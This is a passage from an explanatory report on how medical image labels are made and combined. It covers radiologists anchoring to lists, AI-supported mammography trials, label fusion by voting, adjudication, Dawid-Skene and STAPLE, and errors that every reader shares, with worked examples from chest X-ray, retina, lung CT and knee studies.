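Suppose three radiologists read 100 films, each with a nodule that the list omits. If each radiologist working without a list would find the nodule 60% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, at least two of the three would miss it on about 35 films. If seeing a list that looks complete lowers each radiologist's chance of finding it to 40%, at least two would miss it on about 65 films. Blinding the radiologists to one another would not prevent this, because the same list influences them all.

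The time saved is also smaller than it appears. The project needed 3,000 readings to produce 381 eligible films, or about eight readings per film. Only 200 of those films were selected, with preference given to rare findings and films with several abnormalities, which raises the figure to 15 readings per selected film. Three radiologists labelling from scratch would need only three readings per film, though each reading would take longer and they would still need a way to find films with rare conditions.

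An experiment could measure how much anchoring occurs. The radiologists could label a random share of the films without a list, and the organisers could compare how many findings they record on those films with how many they record on the rest. The organisers could also deliberately leave a few findings off the lists and count how many of them the radiologists catch.

### Software as one of the two readers

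Screening programmes are now testing AI in place of some human readings, which will change what their records mean when used as labels. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. The software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

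The AI-supported group did at least as well as the group given standard double reading. HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was small, so the trial established only that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin. According to epocrates, sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than with standard double reading (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in screen reading, although its headline suggests more interval cancers. If standard practice means two readings per woman, the AI group had about 1.1, so roughly seven women in eight had only one human reader.

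Labels from the AI group may well be more accurate overall, since the programme found a larger share of the cancers, but the remaining errors will be distributed differently. Suppose the software gives a low risk score to 100 mammograms that show cancer, and that one radiologist would miss 40 of these while two would both miss 30. Sending them to one reader instead of two then labels ten more cancers as normal in the dataset. The software already underrates cancers like these ten, and a new model trained on the labels could learn to do the same, even though a human made every final decision.

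The highlighted areas are a second way for the software to affect the labels. De Vries and colleagues cite research in which incorrect AI assessments swayed breast radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced. Radiologists are therefore more likely to recall a patient when the software marks a harmless area, although follow-up tests will usually correct the label. They may also pay less attention to a cancer that the software fails to mark, and there may be no follow-up test to correct that label.

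England is about to try a more direct substitution. A trial called EDITH will enrol 700,000 women to test whether software can replace the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that it would run at 30 sites. Recruitment is only now beginning, so there are no results yet.

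Software could be a useful second reader even if it is no more accurate than a human, provided it misses different cancers. In the English screening data discussed earlier, both members of a human pair missed 17.0% of cancers. If software missed as many cancers as one human reader, but its misses had a correlation of 0.4 with that reader's instead of about 0.72, both would miss about 11.6%. The actual correlation could be higher than 0.4, because developers train such software on mammograms from similar screening programmes, where a cancer that both readers missed and nobody diagnosed later is labelled normal.

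Anyone who later uses these records will need to know which version of the software was running, what score it gave and whether the radiologist saw its marks. Without this information, a company could test an updated version on labels that the previous version had helped to create, and errors shared by both versions would count as correct. Labels from the women in MASAI who had standard double reading partly avoid this problem, because their radiologists worked without the AI.

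## Panels, adjudication and statistical label fusion

Dataset builders combine the opinions of three or more readers in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Independent labels from three or more readers | The most common label | Occasion error, and any bias that most of the readers don't share |
| Discussion (adjudication) | Independent labels, then comments and a second look at disagreements | An agreed label | Oversights that one reader can point out, and differences over definitions |
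| Senior review | Several readers' labels and the judgement of one or two senior colleagues | The senior colleagues' label | Mistakes that the senior colleagues notice |
| Statistical model | Every label, with a record of who gave it | A probability for each scan and estimated error rates for each reader | The influence of less accurate readers, and differences in threshold |

### Counting votes

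Voting works well when each reader is usually right and the readers' errors are unrelated. If three such readers each find 80% of diseased scans and clear 95% of healthy ones, the majority finds 89.6% and clears 99.3%. In 1,000 scans, 100 of them diseased, the vote produces about 17 wrong labels, compared with 65 from one reader. The gain is smaller in practice because readers tend to be wrong about the same scans.

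Majority voting worsens any bias that most readers share, including a tendency to overlook certain findings. If three readers each independently notice 40% of faint rib fractures, a majority vote finds only 35%, even though 78% are noticed by at least one reader.

A vote can overturn many of a single reader's labels. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels*, Gündel, Ghesu and colleagues (2019) treated the labels on 565 chest films from a large American cancer screening trial as one reader's opinion. They chose 50 films with a positive label for each of 12 abnormalities, plus 50 with none, and two more radiologists read them all. On average, the two agreed in rejecting 49% of the original positive labels, which a majority vote would therefore reverse. This share ranged from 8% for bone and soft-tissue lesions to 74% for granulomas (small lumps of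 inflamed tissue).

These figures probably exaggerate the original readers' error rate. Films chosen because a reader called them positive will include unusually many of that reader's false positives. Gündel and colleagues also suspect that the trial's readers had prior knowledge of the patients. And because the same two radiologists reread every film, they would outvote the original reader whenever both had a higher threshold for calling a film positive.

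Duggan and colleagues tested how repeatable a vote is by having two separate panels label the same 1,100 chest films. For each film, the first panel consisted of three radiologists from a group of four, and the second of three from a group of five. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is interpreted like kappa.

| Finding | One reader against another | Majority votes of two panels | Positive if anyone on the panel said so | After discussion within each panel |
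|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema, at least moderate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

No single voting rule suits every label in a dataset. The majority votes agreed better than individual readers did for every finding, but for fractures, counting any positive reading did better still, as one would expect if the main problem is that readers overlook them. The same rule removed the whole gain for airspace opacity, where readers mostly disagree about what to call something they can all see.

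Even the best of these figures shows considerable disagreement between panels. For oedema and nodules, two panels of three radiologists each agreed less than two individual radiologists did about an enlarged heart.

### Discussing the disagreements

In the discussion stage of the same study, the radiologists worked online at different times. Each looked again at the disputed films and could see the other panel members' labels and comments. Duggan and colleagues hid the members' names so that senior or forceful radiologists would not dominate. Two rounds resolved 88% of the disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest.

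Discussion helped most with errors that one panel member could point out to the others. When any member had marked a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it. In one case, two radiologists had called a heart normal until the third measured its width against that of the chest and convinced them otherwise. Most disputes about oedema, in contrast, ended with the panel calling the film negative.

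Each panel still had its own threshold. After discussion, the second panel found 25 to 66 more positives than the first for every finding except fractures. Both panels discussed one possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions. Agreement about nodules fell slightly because the second panel often chose "hedge" where the first said "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as positive. Discussion can therefore replace three individual offsets with one collective offset that applies to every scan the panel labels.

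In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much discussion changes a vote on photographs of the retina. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which doctors grade as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, then discussed every image on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus.

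The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 images (6%) and was more severe on 97 of them. Most of the 1,813 eyes were healthy, so the changes affected a much larger share of the diseased ones. By the final grades, 335 images showed some retinopathy, and 80 of these had been healthy by majority vote. Of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease, 25 (12%) had been in a lower category by majority vote, and individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

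The true miss rates may be higher, because the specialists never discussed an eye that all three had wrongly graded as healthy.

Three general ophthalmologists had also graded the set, and a retina specialist examined the 193 images on which their majority vote differed from the final grade. The main reason for the difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, in 69 cases. In another 39 it was an artefact, and in most of these the final grade was lower than the majority's. Krause and colleagues explain that dust or a lens defect often leaves the same spot on many photographs from one camera. A grader who mistakes the spot for disease will do so repeatedly, and if two of the three make this mistake, the vote is wrong every time. In a discussion, one grader who recognises the dust can correct the others.

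Discussion also changed the definitions. The specialists began with different boundaries between grades, and some had used a different distance from the centre of vision when judging swelling. They resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise rules, which each later described as stricter than everyday practice. This makes the labels more consistent, but they follow one panel's rules, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

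Full adjudication is slow, so developers tend to keep it for small sets. Krause and colleagues trained on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used adjudicated grades only for 3,737 tuning images and the test set. *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) took a similar approach to test models for pneumothorax, opacity, nodules or masses, and fractures. Discussion brought the radiologists closer to consensus, according to Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. The models are now dated, but RSNA announced that the team also released its adjudicated labels for thousands of ChestX-ray14 films, which other researchers can still use.

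### Giving senior colleagues the last word

Three radiologists independently labelled each of the 3,000 test films in VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi chest X-ray collection. Two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the labels, discussed the disagreements with each other and decided the final labels. The training films had no such review, so Nguyen and colleagues summarise the three readings of each film by majority vote.

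The two parts of the collection contain strikingly different amounts of disease.

| Finding | Training films, majority of three | Test films, after senior review |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation between the air sacs) | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Calcification | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Atelectasis | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Nodule or mass | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Enlarged aorta | 15.7% | 7.3% |

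Nguyen and colleagues chose the 18,000 films at random from one pool, and the share of films with no finding is about the same in the training and test sets. Yet interstitial lung disease is seven times as common in the test set. Differences between the patients probably don't explain this. Among films with a recorded age, the median is 32 in the test set and 44 in the training set. That might account for fewer enlarged aortas in the test set, but not for more scarring and calcification.

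The labelling method probably explains much of the gap. A vote records a finding only if two radiologists give it the same name, and several of the collection's categories overlap. If one radiologist writes "infiltration", another "consolidation" and the third "lung opacity", no label gets a majority. A senior reviewer can see that all three mean the same patch and choose one name for it, or accept a nodule that only one of them noticed. The imbalance described earlier, in which three radiologists read nearly all the abnormal training films, may also have contributed.

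A model trained on the voted labels would appear to miss a great deal of interstitial lung disease on the test films, even if it had learned those labels perfectly. The reviewers may well have been right, but no one can measure their influence from the released files, which contain only the final test labels, without the three original readings or the readers' identities. If the same two people reviewed most of the films, any habit they shared would be in the reference standard for the whole collection.

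### Four opinions on every nodule

The best-known collection of lung nodules was deliberately built without choosing a final answer, and its radiologists were not required to agree. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes 1,018 chest CT scans, each read by radiologists at four different institutions, with twelve radiologists taking part in total. In the first round, each radiologist marked nodules without seeing the others' marks. In the second, each saw all four sets of marks, without names, and could keep, change, delete or add to their own.

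At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more. All four radiologists marked 928 of these, about 35%, and only one marked 777. Each radiologist had to review the nodules that the others had marked, so for most of these 777, the other three had seen the mark and decided that the lesion did not qualify.

The radiologists disagreed partly about size. If a mark for a nodule smaller than 3 mm also counts as agreement, all four agreed on 1,547 of the 2,669 lesions, or 58%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as a nodule, which the organisers had deliberately left undefined because they doubted it could be defined in words.

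Anyone who uses the collection must decide how many radiologists have to mark a nodule for it to count, and this choice changes the number of targets almost threefold, from 928 to 2,669. *Assessment of radiologist performance in the detection of lung nodules* measured how such choices affect test results, using reference standards built from different combinations of two or three of four thoracic radiologists. The number of "true" nodules in the same scans ranged from 15 to 89, and the average sensitivity of the remaining radiologists ranged from 51% to 83%, depending on the rule for combining marks.

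Simple mistakes remained after four readings and a second look. A later check flagged possible mistakes in 449 of the 1,018 scans, such as stray marks or a nodule marked by three radiologists but not the fourth. The radiologist said the mark was intentional in only 25 of those scans.

The collection is still in use. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, from September 2026, takes its reference outlines from it. But the files are of limited use for studying reader bias because they include only the marks from after the second round, when the radiologists had already influenced one another. The organisers also removed the radiologists' identities and changed their order from scan to scan, so no one can follow one reader's habits across scans.

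### Estimating how accurate each reader is

A vote gives everyone equal weight. If the files record who gave each label, a statistical model can give more weight to the readers who appear to be more accurate. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene algorithm, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. For yes-or-no labels, it works like this:

1. Guess the probability that each scan shows disease, for example by taking the share of its readers who called it positive.
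2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. A scan with a probability of 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a diseased scan and 0.33 of a healthy one.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate each scan's probability of disease.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step multiplies the odds of disease by one factor for each reader:

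odds of disease = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × the readers' factors

The factor is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a reader who says positive, and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for one who says negative.

In a hypothetical dataset with a disease prevalence of 0.20, reader A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95. If A labels a scan positive and the other two label it negative, the majority label is negative, but the odds of disease are 0.25 × 45 × 0.526 × 0.526, or 3.12, a probability of 76%.

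Counting scans gives the same answer. Of 10,000 scans, 2,000 show disease. A detects 1,800 of these, of which B and C both miss 450 (a quarter). Of the 8,000 healthy scans, A wrongly flags 160, and B and C both clear about 144 of those. So 450 of the 594 scans that only A flags show disease. The two negative readings are weak evidence against disease because B and C each miss half of all cases.

The result depends heavily on the estimate for A. If A's specificity were really 0.90, about 722 healthy scans would have the same pattern, and the probability of disease would be only 38%.

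Without correct answers, the algorithm has to infer each reader's accuracy from how often the readers agree. Three readers can answer yes or no in eight patterns. The shares of scans with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and a sensitivity and specificity for each reader. Two readers provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Double reading by one pair therefore can't show which of the two is more accurate, however many scans they read.

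The calculation also assumes that, among scans with the same true status, one reader's errors are unrelated to another's. Suppose B and C trained together and always give the same answer. The algorithm then fits the data best by treating both as perfect and A as wrong whenever A disagrees with them. If B and C share a bad habit, the algorithm gives less weight to A, the only reader who could have corrected it.

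*CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2021) used a modified version of the algorithm. The dataset has 30,083 ChestX-ray14 films of patients with breathing tubes, feeding tubes or central venous catheters. Forty-three labellers, including radiologists, trainees and other hospital doctors, judged whether each tube's position was normal, borderline or abnormal. About 30% of the films had two independent labels and 10% had three.

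The algorithm estimated how reliable each person was for each category and produced a consensus label for the films with two or three labels. Experienced labellers then reviewed 5,100 randomly chosen consensus labels and found discrepancies in about 15%. Tang and colleagues treated the reviewed labels as correct and ran the algorithm again, which gave it information beyond the labellers' agreement with each other. The discrepancies show that a statistical consensus still needs checking, but without a similar review of simple majority labels, they do not show whether the algorithm did better than a vote.

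They also allowed people with high estimated accuracy to label films alone from then on. This saves time, but a person can get a high estimate by sharing the majority's labelling habits, and nobody would then check whether those habits are right.

### Combining outlines

STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) applies the same idea to outlines, treating each point in the image as a separate yes-or-no case. It starts with a guess at the true outline, uses all the points to estimate each reader's sensitivity and specificity, and then recalculates the probability that each point belongs to the tumour or organ. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. The final outline includes the points with a probability above one half.

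Most of an image lies well outside the outline, which can make a careless reader look accurate. Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 points in an image of 100,000, and a reader outlines all of it plus 300 healthy points around the edge. The reader's specificity is 99.7%. Cropping the image to 3,000 points first would lower the specificity of the same outline to 85%. The weight a reader gets can therefore depend on how tightly the researchers crop the image.

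Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021), in *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty*, compared STAPLE with a majority vote on 15 brain MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis, which seven readers from three centres had outlined. Both methods led to the same conclusions about how the readers differed, except that the voted outlines were somewhat larger. The researchers used the vote for the rest of the study because it was easier to interpret.

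Vincent and colleagues measured each reader's bias as the average difference in volume between that reader's outlines and the consensus. Readers from the same centre had very similar biases, probably because senior colleagues at each centre had trained the junior ones who drew the outlines. Four of the seven readers came from one centre, so they decided the vote whenever they agreed. Vincent and colleagues doubt that STAPLE would solve this, because once the four dominate the first round, the algorithm gives the other three less and less weight. They suggest giving one vote to each centre rather than to each reader.

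The main experiment trained a separate network on each reader's outlines. To measure each network's uncertainty, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each test image ten times and recorded how much the predictions varied. Networks trained on larger outlines were more uncertain. Bias accounted for 60% of the variation in uncertainty between networks in the multiple sclerosis data, and for 93% in a second collection of 40 spinal cord scans. These percentages are rough because the two datasets had only seven and four readers, respectively. Low uncertainty does not show that a reader is unbiased, since readers who drew small outlines also produced more confident networks.

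Combining readers from different centres helped more than combining readers from the same centre. A network trained on the consensus of all seven readers had 30% lower uncertainty than the average network trained on one reader. For the centre with four readers, training on their consensus gave slightly higher uncertainty than training on its readers individually, while for the centre with two, it gave lower uncertainty. Dice scores showed a similar pattern.

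| Training outlines | Dice score |
|---|---|
| One reader (average of seven) | 0.42 |
| Consensus of four readers at centre 1 | 0.47 |
| Consensus of two readers at centre 2 | 0.46 |
| One reader at centre 3 | 0.43 |
| Consensus of all seven | 0.52 |

The researchers scored each network against the same kind of outline it had learned from, so a higher score means the outlines were easier to predict, not that they were closer to the true lesions. The consensus of all seven centres also drew on more readers than any single centre's, which may explain part of the gain. Still, the result is what one would expect from averaging if colleagues have similar biases.

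### Keeping each reader's labels

Fusion usually produces one label per scan and discards the disagreement between readers. Another approach keeps every reader's labels and trains the model to learn both what is in the image and how each reader's labels differ from that. Le and colleagues call such methods one-stage because they estimate the true labels and train the model together. A two-stage method produces the final labels first and then trains the model on them.

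One method, tested on the VinDr-CXR films, first merges the boxes that different radiologists drew around the same abnormality, then gives boxes with more support more weight in training. Against the senior reviewers' test labels, a detector trained this way had a precision score of 0.158, compared with 0.121 to 0.132 for detectors trained on one radiologist's boxes. But training a separate detector for each radiologist and merging the outputs scored 0.154, so most of the gain came from using three radiologists' opinions rather than from how they were combined.

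A one-stage method from June 2026 makes each reader's bias an explicit number. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, used 6,644 ultrasound images of the prostate. Three researchers outlined each one, and a clinician then refined their majority outline. For each point in an image, the model estimates a reference score for how strongly the image suggests prostate. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar scores to similar-looking points and also estimates how uncertain each score is. It then adds one bias and one amount of variability for each annotator:

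probability that annotator a includes the point = Φ((reference score + bias of a) / √(1 + image uncertainty + variability of a))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A point exactly on the reference boundary has a score of 0. The table shows how likely each annotator is to include that point, using the values the model learned and ignoring uncertainty from the image.

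| Annotator | Learned bias | Learned variability | Chance of including a boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.208 | 60% |
| 2 | −1.042 | 0.946 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.738 | 72% |
| Clinician | 0 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) | 50% |

Annotator 2 draws tight outlines and annotator 3 generous ones. A developer could use numbers like these to decide whom to retrain. The model's probabilities were also more reliable than those of separate networks for each annotator or of an earlier multi-reader method. Its outlines were about as accurate as the earlier method's. When Li and colleagues artificially varied the bias and the variability, changing the bias did much more damage to the probabilities.

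Li and colleagues estimate one bias per annotator, which can represent only reader offset. A reader who draws the prostate too large only when it is enlarged would be given an average bias that is wrong for every patient. They leave errors that depend on the image to future work. They interpret each annotator's variability as that person's own inconsistency, but nobody appears to have outlined the same image twice, so the estimate could equally include reader-by-case error.

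The zero point for reader bias is also a choice. Training pushes the three researchers' biases to add up to zero and fixes the clinician's bias at zero. Some choice is unavoidable, because the labels can only be used to estimate how readers differ from one another. If every reader's impression of a scan is too high by the same amount, their labels are identical to those of unbiased readers looking at a scan with stronger signs of disease. Votes, panels, Dawid-Skene and STAPLE share this limitation. If the three researchers and the clinician all drew the prostate 2 mm too large, the learned biases would still add up to zero, and the reference outline would be 2 mm too large.

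## Errors that all readers share

Two readers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and in 30 of them it is not visible on the scan. Two skilled readers might both label the other 70 patients with the disease positive and everyone else negative. Their kappa would be 1, but their sensitivity would be 70%, and a third reader would miss the same 30 patients.

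In *Chest X-ray for predicting mortality and the need for ventilatory support*, two readers of COVID-19 patients' films agreed on the type of opacity with a kappa of 0.90. Yet both called the films of six patients negative, although these patients had tested positive by PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material. The six labels may be correct if they mean "no sign of pneumonia", but they are wrong if they mean "no COVID-19".

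### What a chest film cannot show

CT shows the chest in slices, so it can reveal disease that a flat radiograph hides. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. They compared the CT findings with the radiologists' reports on the radiographs and with reports from five AI models that were given only the radiographs.

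| Finding on CT | Patients | Named in the radiologist's report | Named by each AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 59 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Emphysema (destroyed air sacs) | 84 | 5 | 2 to 17 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 | 1 to 41 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 | 43 to 145 |
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 | 42 to 200 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 52 to 65 |

Pericardial effusion is the clearest example of a limit in the method. Fluid and heart muscle look alike on a film, so an effusion may enlarge the heart's outline without the cause being visible. Four of the five models detected none of the 59 effusions. The fifth detected three but also reported eight that did not exist. Such models usually learn from radiologists' reports, so their failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that the films contain no clue.

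A film can also make every reader see something that isn't there. *High Discordance of Chest X-ray and CT for Detection of Pulmonary Opacities* (Self, Courtney and colleagues, 2012) compared chest X-rays with CT scans in 3,423 patients from 12 American emergency departments. Radiologists reported opacities on 309 films, but CT confirmed only 83. CT also showed opacities in 108 patients whose films had none, which gives the films a sensitivity of 43.5%. Self and colleagues suggest that a shallow breath, poor positioning or briefly collapsed lung tissue may have produced some of the false opacities. A second radiologist reading the same films would see these false opacities too.

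Only one radiologist read each of those films, so some of the errors were probably ones that a colleague would have caught. When several radiologists read the same films, their results put an upper limit on the errors they all share. In *Leveraging Deep Learning Decision-Support System in Specialized Oncology Center*, five radiologists read 300 films and had sensitivities for lung lesions of 29%, 45%, 67%, 70% and 81%. The best reader found 81% of the lesions, so at most 19% were missed by all five. The weakest reader missed 71%, so at least one other reader found at least 52 of those 71 percentage points.

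### A grading scale that leaves something out

Readers can also apply a scale correctly and still miss what matters to the patient. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade of osteoarthritis. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or their knees have painful damage that the scale doesn't measure.

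Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation with X-rays of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the knees in the student experiment. They trained a network to predict the pain score each patient reported for each knee. They also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features recorded by radiologists, which helped it learn medically relevant patterns, but they used its pain prediction as the severity score. They then tested the network on 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients kept out of training.

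The pain score runs from 0 to 100. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. Pierson and colleagues used a regression to estimate how large this gap would be between patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and between patients with the same score from the network.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same radiologist's grade | Gap at the same network score |
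|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

Better images alone did little to explain the racial gap. For the 22% of observations with an MRI, radiologists' standard MRI scores accounted for 2% of it, while the network's score from the X-ray accounted for 52%. A second radiologist using either scale would have recorded the same kinds of feature and left out the same ones.

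Pierson and colleagues found that the network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it did so better than the radiologists' grade within every group. The network had therefore learned more than group membership. These checks do not rule out that it also recognised patients' race and learned that Black patients report more pain, which would shrink the gap without revealing anything about knees.

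In a more informative experiment, Pierson and colleagues retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned a link between being Black and pain. It still reduced the racial gap by roughly a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced it by 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers credit the difference to the diverse training data, which may have contained painful features that are rarer in non-Black patients. Part of the difference could also come from recognising race, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

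Networks can find other shortcuts in these images. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on X-rays from the same knee study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Murphy reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health notes that such predictions have no medical basis. Pierson and colleagues had guarded against one kind of shortcut by training on four of the study's five clinics and testing on the fifth. On average, the network still accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the new clinic, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade.

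Nobody has identified what the network detected in the knee images. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson and colleagues assume a cause inside the knee without explaining it. The network's score did predict later worsening of the radiologists' own grade, which suggests it captured some real disease, though the association was weak.

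Pain is also an imperfect target. Two people with the same damage can feel or report different amounts of pain, so a label based on pain is a poor measure of cartilage loss. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grades. The study gives good evidence that the standard grades miss something related to pain, but it doesn't establish that all of it is in the knee.

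### Rules and habits that readers learn together

The enlarged hearts in Seoul are a different kind of omission, because they were visible on the films. The model that raised the fewest false alarms identified 52 of the 75 enlarged hearts and wrongly flagged 51 of the other 403 patients. The radiologists' reports mentioned only 16 of the 75. The median report was five words long, and Lim and colleagues say that Korean radiologists usually write concisely. The most likely explanation is that the department's radiologists saw many of the enlarged hearts but didn't think them worth mentioning in patients with a fever or breathlessness.

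They may also have been cautious because about half of the films were front-to-back views, which make the heart look larger than it is. Either way, a colleague who had learned the same conventions would probably have left the heart out too.

Written labelling rules also produce errors that all readers share. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested software on 940 patients from Turkey and Bulgaria. They treated every nodule smaller than 6 mm as undetectable on a radiograph, in line with the size thresholds that doctors use to manage nodules on CT. Lim and colleagues counted nodules from 4 mm. A 5 mm nodule is therefore positive under Lim's rule and negative under Basar's, even if every reader sees it and measures it correctly. A model trained on either set of labels would learn that set's size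 cutoff as well as the signs of disease.

### What outside evidence reveals and distorts

Evidence from outside the scan can expose shared errors, but each source of it has weaknesses of its own.

| Outside standard | Reader errors it can expose | New bias it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | False alarms, and mistakes about what a visible lump is | Doctors rarely biopsy anything that looks normal, and a needle can miss the tumour |
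| Better imaging, such as CT after a radiograph | Disease that the first method hides or imitates | Patients who get the second scan are unusual, and a person still has to read it |
| Laboratory test | Infections that readers miss or confuse with something else | The test can miss infections, and an infected patient may have normal lungs |
| Later diagnosis | Disease that every reader passed | Some of it began after the scan, and some never comes to light |
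| Patient outcome, such as pain, surgery or death | Signs that the grading scale leaves out | Outcomes also depend on treatment, money and life outside the hospital |

When CT is the reference, the measured sensitivity of radiographs depends heavily on who gets scanned. NEJM Journal Watch describes a French study of 308 adults with suspected pneumonia who each had a radiograph and a CT. CT found signs of pneumonia in 40 of the 120 patients with negative radiographs and ruled it out in 56 of the 188 with positive ones. If CT confirmed the other 132, the radiographs' sensitivity was 77%, far above the 43.5% in the American study. The two studies tested very different groups. The American patients came from research on blood clots in the lung, and only 5.6% had an opacity on CT.

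Doctors often order a CT because the radiograph was unclear. *Diagnostic accuracy of lung ultrasonography combined with procalcitonin* suggests that this lowered the sensitivity it reports for radiographs, because patients whose radiographs showed an obvious pneumonia had less reason to have a CT.

CT shows abnormalities that no one could fairly expect a reader to see on a film. Basar and colleagues therefore had radiologists look at each film beside its CT and decide whether the abnormality was visible on the film. The resulting labels suit a model that will be given only films, but they make the reference standard depend on readers' judgement again. A radiologist who knows from the CT where a nodule is may call it visible on the film even if nobody would have noticed it otherwise. The radiologists worked in teams that decided by consensus, so Basar and colleagues could not measure how often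 two independent teams would have agreed.

Other CT findings may not matter to the patient. In *The Utility of Computed Tomography of the Chest*, a 2026 study of people with acute leukaemia, 14 of 17 patients with a normal film had an abnormal CT, but the findings were not clinically significant in four of the 14.

Laboratory tests can be wrong when readers are right. Of the 340 COVID-19 patients in the X-ray study, 27 had a negative first PCR test and a positive one later. All 27 already had signs of pneumonia on the film, so a developer who relied on the first test would have counted these correct readings as false positives. *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands* reports on 35 patients with a suspicious CT and a negative PCR. Nine had another respiratory virus, which supports the PCR result, but doctors considered COVID-19 likely in seven.

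Doctors can also make a diagnosis from the whole medical record. In *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia*, three physicians did this using fixed criteria. Judged against their diagnoses, radiologists had identified 69% of the pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 78% of the other patients. A review like this can expose errors that radiologists share, but only if the radiologist's report has little influence on the diagnosis, because otherwise the report is partly being checked against itself.

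Surgery is an outcome that hospitals record reliably, but *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, warns that it also reflects access to care. The review found that models predicted knee surgery better than they predicted worsening on scans (median AUC 0.87 against 0.78).

Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, show how large that problem could be. They used software to sort 20,030 American patients into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In the group whose pain was worse than their X-ray grade suggested, the typical pain score was 8 out of 10, 54% of patients were Black, and 54.5% had a knee replacement at some point. In the group with the most joint damage, 29% were Black, and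 85.2% had a knee replacement even though the typical pain score was only 4. If surgeons rely on X-ray grades when choosing patients, a model trained to predict surgery will partly learn the grading scale, so surgery is not a fully independent check on that scale.

### When only suspicious scans go to biopsy

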